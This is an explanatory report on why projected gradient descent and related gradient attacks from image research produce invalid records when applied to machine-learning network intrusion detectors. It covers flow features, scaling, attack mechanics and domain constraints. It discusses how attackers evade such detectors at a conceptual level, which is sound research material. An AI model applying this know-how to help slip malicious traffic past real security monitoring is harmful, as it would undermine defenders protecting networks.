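# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks such as PGD do not transfer directly to structured network traffic features

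## Network traffic detectors and the records they read

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a trained machine-learning model misclassifies it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to make one, repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the model's error while keeping the total change within a limit. Researchers developed PGD on images, where pixels can take almost any value and a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. Others later applied it to models that detect attacks in network traffic, where it often returns a row of numbers that no traffic could have produced. This happens because of what those models take as input and where the numbers come from.

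### What a detector does

An intrusion detection system monitors a machine or a network for signs of misuse and raises an alert when it finds them. Many systems used in industry, including Snort and Suricata, compare network traffic with signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, points out that a simple substitution can get an attack past a signature and that people have to keep writing new signatures. A machine-learning system instead learns its criteria from examples of past traffic, each labeled, for example, "benign" or "malicious". Here, *detector* means a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) that uses a machine-learning model to classify traffic.

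It is hard to establish how many organisations rely on machine-learning detectors. Flood calls commercial use rare, while Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, describe such models as increasingly part of security operations centres. Use is probably growing from a low base, which would make both descriptions correct. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, report that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

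In the set-up that Verkerken and colleagues describe, a machine sends packets, a router captures them, an extraction program summarises each exchange as a row of numbers, and a model classifies the row without access to the packets. If the model classifies the row as malicious, an alert goes to a human operator. Their example is a port scan, in which one machine probes others for open services. One probe becomes a row recording a TCP exchange from port 60251 to port 9900, with 650 bytes sent in 8 packets and 513 bytes received in 7.

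### Packets, ports and flags

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and control information in fixed fields, and usually a payload, which is the data itself. One header field holds a number identifying the transport protocol, and nearly all the traffic in studies of detectors uses TCP, UDP or ICMP. TCP sets up a connection between two machines, keeps the data in order and resends whatever gets lost. Email, remote logins and much of the web use it. UDP sends separate messages without setting up a connection, which suits short exchanges such as looking up a web address. ICMP carries error reports and network tests such as ping.

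TCP and UDP packets, unlike ICMP packets, also carry two port numbers, one for each end, between 0 and 65,535. The destination port directs a packet to the right program on the receiving machine. Common services have customary ports, such as 22 for remote login over SSH, 80 for unencrypted web pages, and 53 for address lookups. Many datasets list the service in a separate column.

A TCP header also has several one-bit flags, which UDP and ICMP headers lack. SYN opens a connection, ACK acknowledges data, PSH marks data for prompt delivery, FIN marks the end of the sender's data, and RST aborts the connection. Every normal TCP connection starts with a three-step handshake in which the client sends a packet with SYN set, the server replies with SYN and ACK set, and the client replies with ACK set. To close the connection in an orderly way, each side sends a FIN.

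### Flow records and raw packets

*Feature extraction* turns packets into the numbers a model takes as input, and papers often write it as a function φ. Most detectors in this literature read flow records. A flow is the set of packets that share five values (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol) within some period of time, and a flow record is a row of statistics about them. The common columns in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey of 89 datasets are the start time, duration, addresses, ports, protocol, packet count, byte count and TCP flags. Some records cover one direction of the exchange, and others cover both in one row. Extractors written for machine learning add many more columns, such as the average packet size or the longest gap between packets.

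Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen's *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* uses the source code of CICFlowMeter, a popular extractor, to explain how it builds these rows. A packet that belongs to no active flow starts a new one. The flow ends when the program treats the connection as closed or when a timeout expires, which was 120 seconds for the dataset studied in the paper. The program then summarizes the flow's packets as a fixed-length vector. Each column is a different summary of the same packets, so the columns cannot vary independently of one another.

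A model can instead read the packets themselves, as selected header fields or raw bytes. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, the same range that Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) give for a pixel in *SoK*, so a packet can look deceptively like a small grey image. Packets hold far more detail than a flow record, including the exact time of each packet and any unencrypted content. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute the popularity of flows to rising traffic volumes and to encryption, which hides the payload but leaves packet counts and sizes visible.

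### The datasets that studies share

Traffic from a working company network would expose private data, so researchers mostly test detectors on public datasets, many of them generated in a laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 studies, in which the same few datasets recur. Four of these datasets are the most relevant to how PGD affects traffic data.

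| Dataset | Traffic | Features | Known defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Simulated air force network, 1998; cleaned-up edition, 2009 | 41 | Obsolete protocols and attacks; doubtful likeness to real networks |
| CTU-13 | Botnet malware running inside a Czech university network, 2011 | 12 (one-way flows) or 15 (two-way) | Background traffic of unknown nature; full packet capture withheld |
| UNSW-NB15 | Output of a commercial traffic generator, 2015 | 49, including the label | Thin documentation of the attacks; wrong labels; simulation artefacts |
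| CICIDS2017 | Scripted users and attacks on a test network, July 2017 | About 80, depending on the tool's version | Badly built flows; wrong labels; one attack that did not work |

NSL-KDD is a corrected version of an older dataset, KDD'99. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that 78% of KDD'99's training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. They removed these, favoured records that simple models got wrong, and kept 125,973 records for training and 22,544 for testing. They also removed two test records with the invalid value "ICMP" in the service column, which shows that a dataset can contain impossible rows before any attack. Some of the 41 features depend on other connections, such as the number made to the same host in the past two seconds. The University of New Brunswick, which distributes the data, acknowledges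 that it may not represent real networks well, and in early 2026 listed it as unavailable. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that experts no longer recommend this family of datasets, though many recent studies still use it.

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) lists 2,540,044 records and nine types of attack in UNSW-NB15. Goldschmidt and Chudá complain that the dataset's makers never described the attacks' parameters or the weaknesses they exploited, so it is hard to tell what a model trained on it has learned to recognise. CTU-13 has the advantage of using real malware. Its makers advise against using the older one-way flows in the Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, and admit in the laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015) that they do not know for sure what the background traffic is.

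The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, in *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, calls realistic background traffic its top priority, and the simulated users do cover web browsing, email, file transfer and remote login. But extracting flows from that traffic introduced errors. Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first FIN, although a TCP connection needs one from each side. The leftover packets, mostly one ACK and one FIN, became separate flows with the original label, and these make up 25.9% of the dataset. After fixing this and other faults, the team had rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic traces. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* documents further labelling flaws. These errors matter for adversarial examples because anyone who uses the original files to learn what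 a legitimate TCP flow looks like will find many flows with no opening SYN, and may conclude that the handshake is optional.

### From a record to a score

In an invented flow record, a client opens a TCP connection and sends 10 packets totaling 6,000 bytes over 2 seconds. The mean packet size is 600 bytes. The smallest packet is 40 bytes (headers with no data) and the largest is 1,500, the usual maximum on an Ethernet network. One packet has the SYN flag set. The server's SYN-ACK isn't counted because the record covers only the packets the client sends. Three real packets of 1,500 bytes, one of 1,260 and six of 40 would produce these values.

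A neural network copes badly with such a row as it stands, because a byte count in the thousands can drown out a SYN count of one. The usual remedy is *min-max scaling*, which maps every numerical column onto the range from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of that column, normally those in the training data. With round numbers for the ranges, the example becomes:

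| Feature | Value | Range | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 0–100 | 0.10 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 0–100,000 | 0.06 |
| Mean packet size | 600 bytes | 0–1,500 | 0.40 |
| Smallest packet | 40 bytes | 0–1,500 | 0.027 |
| Largest packet | 1,500 bytes | 0–1,500 | 1.00 |
| Duration | 2 s | 0–100 s | 0.02 |
| SYN packets | 1 | 0–10 | 0.10 |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP, UDP, ICMP | (1, 0, 0) |

After scaling, the same change corresponds to different amounts in different features. A change of 0.01 is one packet in the first row, 1,000 bytes in the second, 15 bytes in the packet-size rows, one second in the duration row and a tenth of a packet in the SYN count.

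The protocol needs separate treatment because it is a category. Writing TCP as 1, UDP as 2 and ICMP as 3 would wrongly place UDP halfway between the other two. *One-hot encoding* avoids this by giving each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. TCP becomes (1, 0, 0) and UDP becomes (0, 1, 0). A service column with dozens of possible values becomes dozens of columns.

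The model therefore receives ten numbers, seven scaled quantities and three protocol columns, and returns a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the flow is to be malicious. The detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold, which is hard to set because attacks are rare. Goldschmidt and Chudá calculate that with one attack per hundred benign flows, a detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign traffic raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The detector scores any vector it receives, without checking whether the ten numbers could belong to a real connection.

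### What the attacker knows and can touch

Vitorino and colleagues divide attacks on such models into *poisoning*, which corrupts the training data, and *evasion*, which changes the input to a trained model, typically so that a malicious flow gets a benign score. PGD, as used in this report, is an evasion method.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. A *white-box* attacker has the model's internal parameters and can therefore calculate how a small change in each input would affect the score, which PGD needs to do. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, liken this to an insider threat and treat it as the worst case, since outsiders seldom obtain the parameters. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and a *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

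White-box access gives an attacker knowledge of the model, but not control over the data it reads. A researcher who runs PGD on a dataset edits the ten numbers directly. Verkerken and colleagues object that a realistic attacker has no access to the router, the extraction program or the detector, and can only change what their own machine sends. Even with complete knowledge of the model, such an attacker could not directly edit the "mean packet size" value.

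"Transfer" has two meanings in this field. In this report, "transfer" on its own means carrying a method over from images to traffic data. The other meaning is *transferability between models*, where an adversarial example built against one model often fools another, even one trained on different data. Black-box attackers exploit this by training a substitute model on the target's outputs and attacking the substitute. Sheatsley and colleagues tested transferability on traffic data with an algorithm that respects the protocol rules they had extracted, and up to 93% of its adversarial examples also fooled other models. Adversarial examples can evidently pass from one traffic detector to another, even though an image method such as PGD does not carry over to traffic unaltered.

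## How projected gradient descent works and why its output is still an image

PGD treats creating an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. It searches for the change to an input that makes the model most wrong while staying below a fixed size. Both "wrong" and "size" must be defined exactly. The definition of size matters more here because the size limit is almost the only part of the method that keeps the altered input close to a real one.

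### The objective and the budget

A classifier's *loss* measures how badly its output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. Training changes the model's parameters to bring the loss down, whereas PGD changes the input to push it up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation. With a limit on size, it reads:

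maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ the change, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The budget ε is the largest change allowed. The label y stays fixed during the search, which is valid only if no change within the budget makes the input actually belong to another class.

The double bars stand for an l_p norm, a measure of the size of a change. For δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) the definition is:

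‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name three versions in wide use. A change of (0.20, 0.05, 0) to a three-pixel image has these sizes:

- l_∞, the largest single change: 0.20
- l_2, the straight-line distance: √(0.20² + 0.05²), or about 0.206
- l_0, the number of values changed: 2

The l_0 count changes only in whole-number steps, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner built a separate procedure for it that repeatedly freezes the pixels that matter least. PGD attacks on images mostly use l_∞ or l_2.

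The points within the budget form a *ball* around x. The l_∞ ball is a cube because every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time. The l_2 ball is round, and an attacker can use an l_2 budget to make a large change to a few pixels or tiny changes to many.

### One iteration

Each iteration starts by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input, x^t. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. A negative entry means that darkening the pixel would raise the loss. Back-propagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the model.

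The attack then takes a step of size α. Under l_∞ it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly α whether its entry is large or tiny. (A pixel whose entry is zero stays put.) This may look crude, but over a short distance the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels. If each pixel may move by up to α, the loss rises most when all of them move by the full α in the helpful direction. Under l_2 the pixels share one total length, so the best step follows the gradient itself, divided by its own l_2 norm. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a one-step attack of this second kind under the name "Fast Gradient L2". With g for the gradient of L(θ, x^t, y) with respect to x^t, the two updates are:

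l_∞: x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(g))

l_2: x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

The symbol Π stands for the *norm projection*. A step can carry the input outside the ball, and Π moves it to the nearest point within the budget. For these two norms a short formula gives that point, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out. With δ as the total change so far:

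l_∞: replace each δ_i by max(−ε, min(ε, δ_i))

l_2: replace δ by δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

Suppose ε is 0.15 and the total change to two pixels has reached (0.20, 0.05). The l_∞ projection trims only changes larger than ε, which gives (0.15, 0.05). The l_2 projection shrinks every change by the same factor, here about 0.73, which gives roughly (0.146, 0.036).

Finally, the attack clips each value to the pixel range, 0 to 1 after scaling, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. The original pixel was inside this range, so moving an out-of-range value back to the nearest edge also brings it closer to the original. The clipped image therefore always stays within the perturbation budget.

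Most versions of PGD start from a random point in the ball instead of x itself, because the loss around an input is uneven and a search that starts in a flat or unlucky spot may get nowhere. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical current recipe on small greyscale images of clothing. The attack starts at a uniformly random point within an l_∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.2, then takes 20 sign steps of a quarter of the budget each, with norm projection and clipping after every step. Four steps can cover the distance from the centre of the ball to its edge, so the rest of the run mostly searches along the edge. To measure robustness, the paper repeats the attack from three random starts and keeps the worst outcome for each image.

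The word "descent" is a leftover. Optimisation textbooks usually minimise, and climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

### Two pixels and three steps

An invented image with two pixels, a and b, illustrates the procedure. The model computes the score 2a − b − 0.5 and assigns class 1 if the score is positive. The original image is (0.6, 0.4), which has a score of 0.30 and is correctly assigned to class 1. The attack uses an l_∞ budget of 0.15 and a step size of 0.06, and it starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

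The loss rises whenever the score falls. The score falls when a gets darker or b gets brighter, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1) everywhere. Each step subtracts 0.06 from a and adds 0.06 to b.

| Step | Point after the sign step | Point after norm projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.48, 0.52) | −0.06 |
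| 3 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.45, 0.55) | −0.15 |

The model is already wrong after the second step. The third step would put each pixel 0.18 from its original value, so the norm projection brings both back to 0.15. Further steps change nothing, because each one moves the image outside the square and the projection returns it to the same corner. Clipping has no effect here, since both pixels stay well between 0 and 1.

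An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The final point corresponds to pixel values of 114.75 and 140.25, which round to 115 and 140. Converting the rounded values back gives a score of about −0.147, and the image is still misclassified.

The same budget lowers the score less under l_2. The best point within a distance of 0.15 is about (0.466, 0.467), and its score of −0.035 is barely enough to flip the class.

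A budget of 0.15 is large, and anyone could see this change because the brighter pixel has become the darker one. Real images need far smaller budgets because they have so many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a sign step of size ε shifts a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The two-pixel model has n = 2 and m = 1.5, which gives the fall of 0.45 in the table. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their weights also averaged 1.5 in size, a budget of about 0.0001, far less than one grey level, would produce the same fall. Weights in a large model are usually smaller, so this comparison exaggerates the effect, but many invisible changes can still add up to a noticeable change in the score. A flow record with ten or eighty columns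 is closer to the two-pixel case.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a practical method from that argument. If neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, a single large step should do most of the damage:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

They named it the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It is exact for a truly linear model, and in the two-pixel example one step of 0.15 reaches the same corner as the three smaller ones. A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after FGSM changed each pixel by up to 0.25. Deep networks also failed. Changing each value in one photograph by 0.007 altered the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

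A deep network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, addressed this by applying the FGSM step repeatedly. Each step moved a pixel by one level out of 255, and they then clipped the image to the budget and the pixel range. For a budget of 16 levels, they took 20 steps. On 50,000 photographs, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but raising the budget to as much as 32 levels added noise and reduced accuracy little further. The repeated version made finer changes and fooled the model more often at moderate budgets.

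Apart from the random start, that is already PGD. Nor was projected gradient descent new as mathematics, since it had long been a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, place an earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues in the same family. Mądry and colleagues made it central by using it for two purposes at once. Their full problem puts the attack inside the training:

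minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In *adversarial training*, PGD finds a damaging change for each training image, and ordinary training then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the changed images correctly. Others later tried this method on traffic detectors. It only gives real protection if PGD comes close to the worst case, and the loss has many separate peaks within the ball, so PGD could stop at a low one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly the same height. The paper conjectures that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones.

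The table gives the accuracy of two of their adversarially trained networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

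For comparison, FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained digit network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The rows also show how much measured accuracy depends on the effort put into the attack. Testing the photograph network with only FGSM would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

### What image researchers run now

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a better search might fool the model where PGD fails. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing the exact value is generally intractable, so how close the bound is to that value depends on the quality of the attack.

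Croce and Hein found several reasons why plain PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. Its fixed step size suits only some models, and it never checks whether the loss is still rising. Cross-entropy loss can also fail when a model is almost certain of its answer, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing that model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

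Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

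AutoAttack is now the usual attack for measuring robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of image models, uses it with fixed budgets of 8/255 in l_∞ or 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l_∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ranking held 186 adversarially trained models by mid-2026. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 under l_∞ had 93.6% accuracy without an attack and 75.28% under attack.

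PGD is still used. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for l_∞, and some papers report results for both PGD and AutoAttack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model scores 42.3% under 100 steps of PGD and 38.8% under AutoAttack, and another scores 48.4% and 42.4%. Gaps of that size matter when ranking models, but a careful PGD run is still useful. Careless implementation may be a bigger problem. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found faults that kept many of them from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

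A ready-made attack can also miss a weakness specific to one defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who advise evaluators to adapt attacks to the defence, use a diverse set of them and verify that each has converged. Testing at a single budget, ε, is another problem. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving ε away from RobustBench's value changed the rank of nearly every defence, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under l_2. They prefer to find the smallest change to each image that fools the model, then plot robust accuracy across all budgets.

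All these successors search more thoroughly than PGD, but they search the same space, a norm ball clipped to the pixel range. That space is right for images. If it contained impossible inputs, a stronger search would return them too, so replacing PGD with AutoAttack could not by itself make the method fit traffic data.

### Why the result is still an image

Pixels all measure brightness on the same scale. A budget of 8/255 lets a pixel change by up to eight grey levels, whether it shows sky or grass. The same limit and step size can therefore be used for every pixel.

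Each pixel can also change independently of the others. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be alike, but nothing requires it, and a file with one odd pixel still opens normally. Chernikova and Oprea say that most attacks of this kind rely on these two properties, a fixed range and independent change. Together they make every point in the box from 0 to 1 an image, although most of these images look like static.

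Clipping is therefore enough to keep the output a valid image. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing the pixel range, which they call a box constraint: clipping after each step, clipping inside the function that the attack optimises, and rewriting the pixels as a function of a new variable so that they cannot leave the range. With their best attack objective, all three succeeded on every image, and the average size of the change differed only moderately, from 3.41 to 4.11 in l_2. They warned that clipping after each step can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the point without correcting the momentum.

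The pixels of a stored image must also be whole numbers. PGD does not enforce this during its steps and rounds at the end. Rounding moves a value by at most half a grey level, which is one sixteenth of an 8/255 budget. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely matters at a budget of 0.1, but that it did matter for their own attacks, which made much smaller changes. They repaired the damage by adjusting one pixel at a time, and this never failed. On ImageNet they could even fool a network by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file format can hold.

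Images go through hardly any feature extraction before they reach the model. The network takes the values in the file as input, perhaps after some resizing or rescaling. In Chernikova and Oprea's terms, the *feature space* (the numbers the model takes as input) is the same as the space of raw data. Someone who has run PGD can therefore save the result directly as an image, without reconstructing anything.

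Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although the attack did not account for the camera. A camera blurs images and shifts their colours, but it mostly turns similar pictures into similar pixels, so much of the adversarial change remains.

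### Where a small norm misleads

The last and least certain condition for PGD to work on images is that the budget must ensure the changed picture still shows what it showed before. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that if the change is small enough, people will see the same picture and give it the same label, so the model's different answer must be an error. In their later experiments, Kurakin and colleagues kept to budgets of at most 16 levels out of 255 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

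The reasoning fails for large budgets. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and misclassifying a grey image is not a fault in the classifier.

An l_p norm can be a poor measure of visible change even for small perturbations, because it compares images pixel by pixel and people do not. A fine chessboard pattern shifted sideways by one square looks the same, yet differs by the maximum amount at every pixel. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotations and shifts of photographs as examples, and adds that a change with a small norm can sometimes greatly alter what people see. Norms also weight all pixels equally, while viewers care more about edges and the main object.

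*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared pixel norms with human judgements of small changes. No value of p gave a norm that matched those judgements, although l_3, which is rarely used, came closest. Several alternatives also failed, including a distance based on the internal values of a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) nevertheless replaces the l_p budget with LPIPS, a distance of that general kind, because earlier work had found that it agreed well with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS may well be a better measure than an l_p norm but still not a good one, at least for very small changes.

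Image researchers know all this and mostly still use the norms. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small l_p changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair, because a model that fails on an invisible change has a real defect, whatever else the norm misses. A poor norm also does limited harm, because if the budget is too large, the attack returns a picture that looks wrong but is still an image.

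### The assumptions behind PGD

PGD works well on images because six assumptions hold, and each supports a particular part of the method. Traffic data may satisfy some of these assumptions and violate others.

1. **All inputs share one unit and range.** A single budget ε and a single step size α then mean the same for every input.
2. **Each input can change alone.** The sign step moves every value according to its own gradient entry, and the l_∞ projection trims each value without regard to the rest.
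3. **Every point in the box is a possible object.** Clipping to the range is then the only check of validity that the attack needs.
4. **Rounding does little.** The attack can treat whole numbers as continuous and tidy them up at the end.
5. **The model reads the object almost directly.** Whoever finds the right numbers also has the object that produces them.
6. **A small norm means that the object is still the same kind of thing.** The label y stays correct, and a changed answer from the model counts as an error.

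## Which rules a perturbed flow record breaks

A *domain constraint* is a rule that every record made from real traffic obeys. A record is *valid* if it satisfies every constraint a study has written down or learned from data. Validity therefore depends on which constraints the study uses, and there is no standard list. Alatwi and Morisset concluded in their review that no formal criteria exist for checking an adversarial flow. They listed what such criteria would have to cover, including which features may change, which values each may take, how features depend on one another, and whether the original attack still works. The last requirement goes beyond validity. A record is *realizable* only if actual traffic could produce it and still do what the sender intended.

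### The rules and their formulas

Most of the formulas below come from Chernikova and Oprea. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues introduced the logical form of the implication in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, and Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*.

| Rule | Formula | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a ≤ x_i ≤ b | A port number lies between 0 and 65,535 |
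| Whole number | x_i ∈ {0, 1, 2, …} | A flow cannot contain 1.5 SYN packets |
| One-hot columns | every x_i ∈ {0, 1}, and Σ x_i = 1 | A flow uses TCP, UDP or ICMP, never a mixture |
| Fixed feature | x′_i = x_i | A sender cannot set the round-trip time |
| Implication | x_k = 1 ⇒ (x_1 ∈ Y_1) ∧ … ∧ (x_n ∈ Y_n) | A UDP flow has no TCP flags |
| Ordering | x_min ≤ x_mean ≤ x_max | The mean packet size lies between the smallest and the largest |
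| Ratio | a·x_j ≤ x_i ≤ b·x_j | Bytes cannot exceed 1,500 times the number of packets |
| Quotient | x_i = x_j / x_k | Mean size = bytes / packets; packet rate = packets / duration |
| Weighted sum | Σ w_i x_i = C | Shares of a total add up to 1 |

Some ranges come from the format of a packet header. The time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through, cannot exceed 255. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) gives 257 as an example of an impossible value. Other ranges are the lowest and highest values in the training data. PGD enforces these automatically when it clips min-max scaled features to the interval from 0 to 1. They are only estimates, because a legitimate download larger than any in the training set would fall outside them.

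*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) narrows the range further, to the values already seen for one class of traffic. In NSL-KDD, denial-of-service floods have scaled packet rates between about 0.75 and 1, so a perturbed flood record has to stay in that interval. This is a stand-in for checking that the attack still works, which nobody can confirm from the feature values alone.

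In each record, the one-hot columns for a feature must contain only zeros and ones, and they must sum to 1. Both conditions are needed because (0.95, 0.05, 0) sums to 1 but contains fractions, and (1, 1, 0) contains only zeros and ones but marks the flow as both TCP and UDP.

Authors disagree about which features are fixed. Alhussien and colleagues fix the protocol, service and connection state, and let byte counts, duration and port numbers change. Chernikova and Oprea assume that an infected machine can add traffic but not remove any, so packet counts, byte counts and duration may only increase. Sheatsley and Papernot's team let their attack change the service, and it then changes the protocol too if the new service requires it. The right choice depends on the traffic. Malware that only has to reach its owner's server can use another protocol, but someone guessing SSH passwords cannot.

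A detector can remain vulnerable even when most of its features are fixed. Sheatsley and colleagues froze random subsets of NSL-KDD's 41 features and perturbed the rest, producing more than 17 million adversarial examples. The success rate began to fall significantly only when about 12 features remained free, and it was still just under 50% with five. The features a real sender controls are not a random subset, so these results are weak evidence about any particular attacker.

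### Protocols, services and flags

In an implication, one feature limits the values of others. Sheatsley and Papernot's team call the limiting feature *primary* and the others *secondary*. For network data the primary feature is the transport protocol, and one of their examples reads:

for every record x: x_TCP ⇒ x_port ∈ {1, …, 65535}

The rules come from recording which features in NSL-KDD occur with each protocol. The dataset has 123 columns after one-hot encoding, of which 112 can occur with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP. A valid UDP record therefore has zeros in more than 90 columns, and a small positive value in any of them breaks a rule.

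Grini and colleagues write the same kind of rule for services. A TCP record's service must come from a list that includes SSH and SMTP (email), and a UDP record's service must come from a list that includes NTP (clock setting) and TFTP (simple file transfer). They use separate lists for connection flags.

Such lists can be wrong. Address lookup (DNS) uses TCP for answers too long for a single UDP message, but Alhussien and colleagues give DNS over TCP as an example of invalid traffic. The 2021 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues correctly allows DNS over both TCP and UDP. Rules learned from data can also forbid a legal combination because it is absent from the dataset. Both mistakes make an attack's output seem less valid than it is.

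### Arithmetic links

The remaining rules in the table come mostly from feature extraction. Chernikova and Oprea call a row of features feasible if some set of raw data produces it through operations such as minimum, maximum, average and total.

The rules therefore depend on the extractor, even for the same traffic. Chernikova and Oprea represented the CTU-13 traffic in two ways. With one row per connection, the columns had to satisfy range, ratio and one-hot rules but had no mathematical dependencies. When they summarised each minute of traffic by port, they got 756 features, and each port's totals, minima and maxima had to be consistent with one another. Extractors also use different formulas. Alhussien and colleagues define the average time between packets as the duration divided by the number of packets, which gives 0.2 seconds for ten packets in 2 seconds. But ten packets have only nine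 gaps, so an extractor that averages the gaps would report 0.22 seconds.

The links between features hold in the original units but may not hold between scaled values. In the running example, the scaled values are 0.06 for bytes and 0.10 for packets. Their quotient is 0.6, but the scaled mean packet size is 0.40. Anyone checking a perturbed record therefore has to undo the scaling first.

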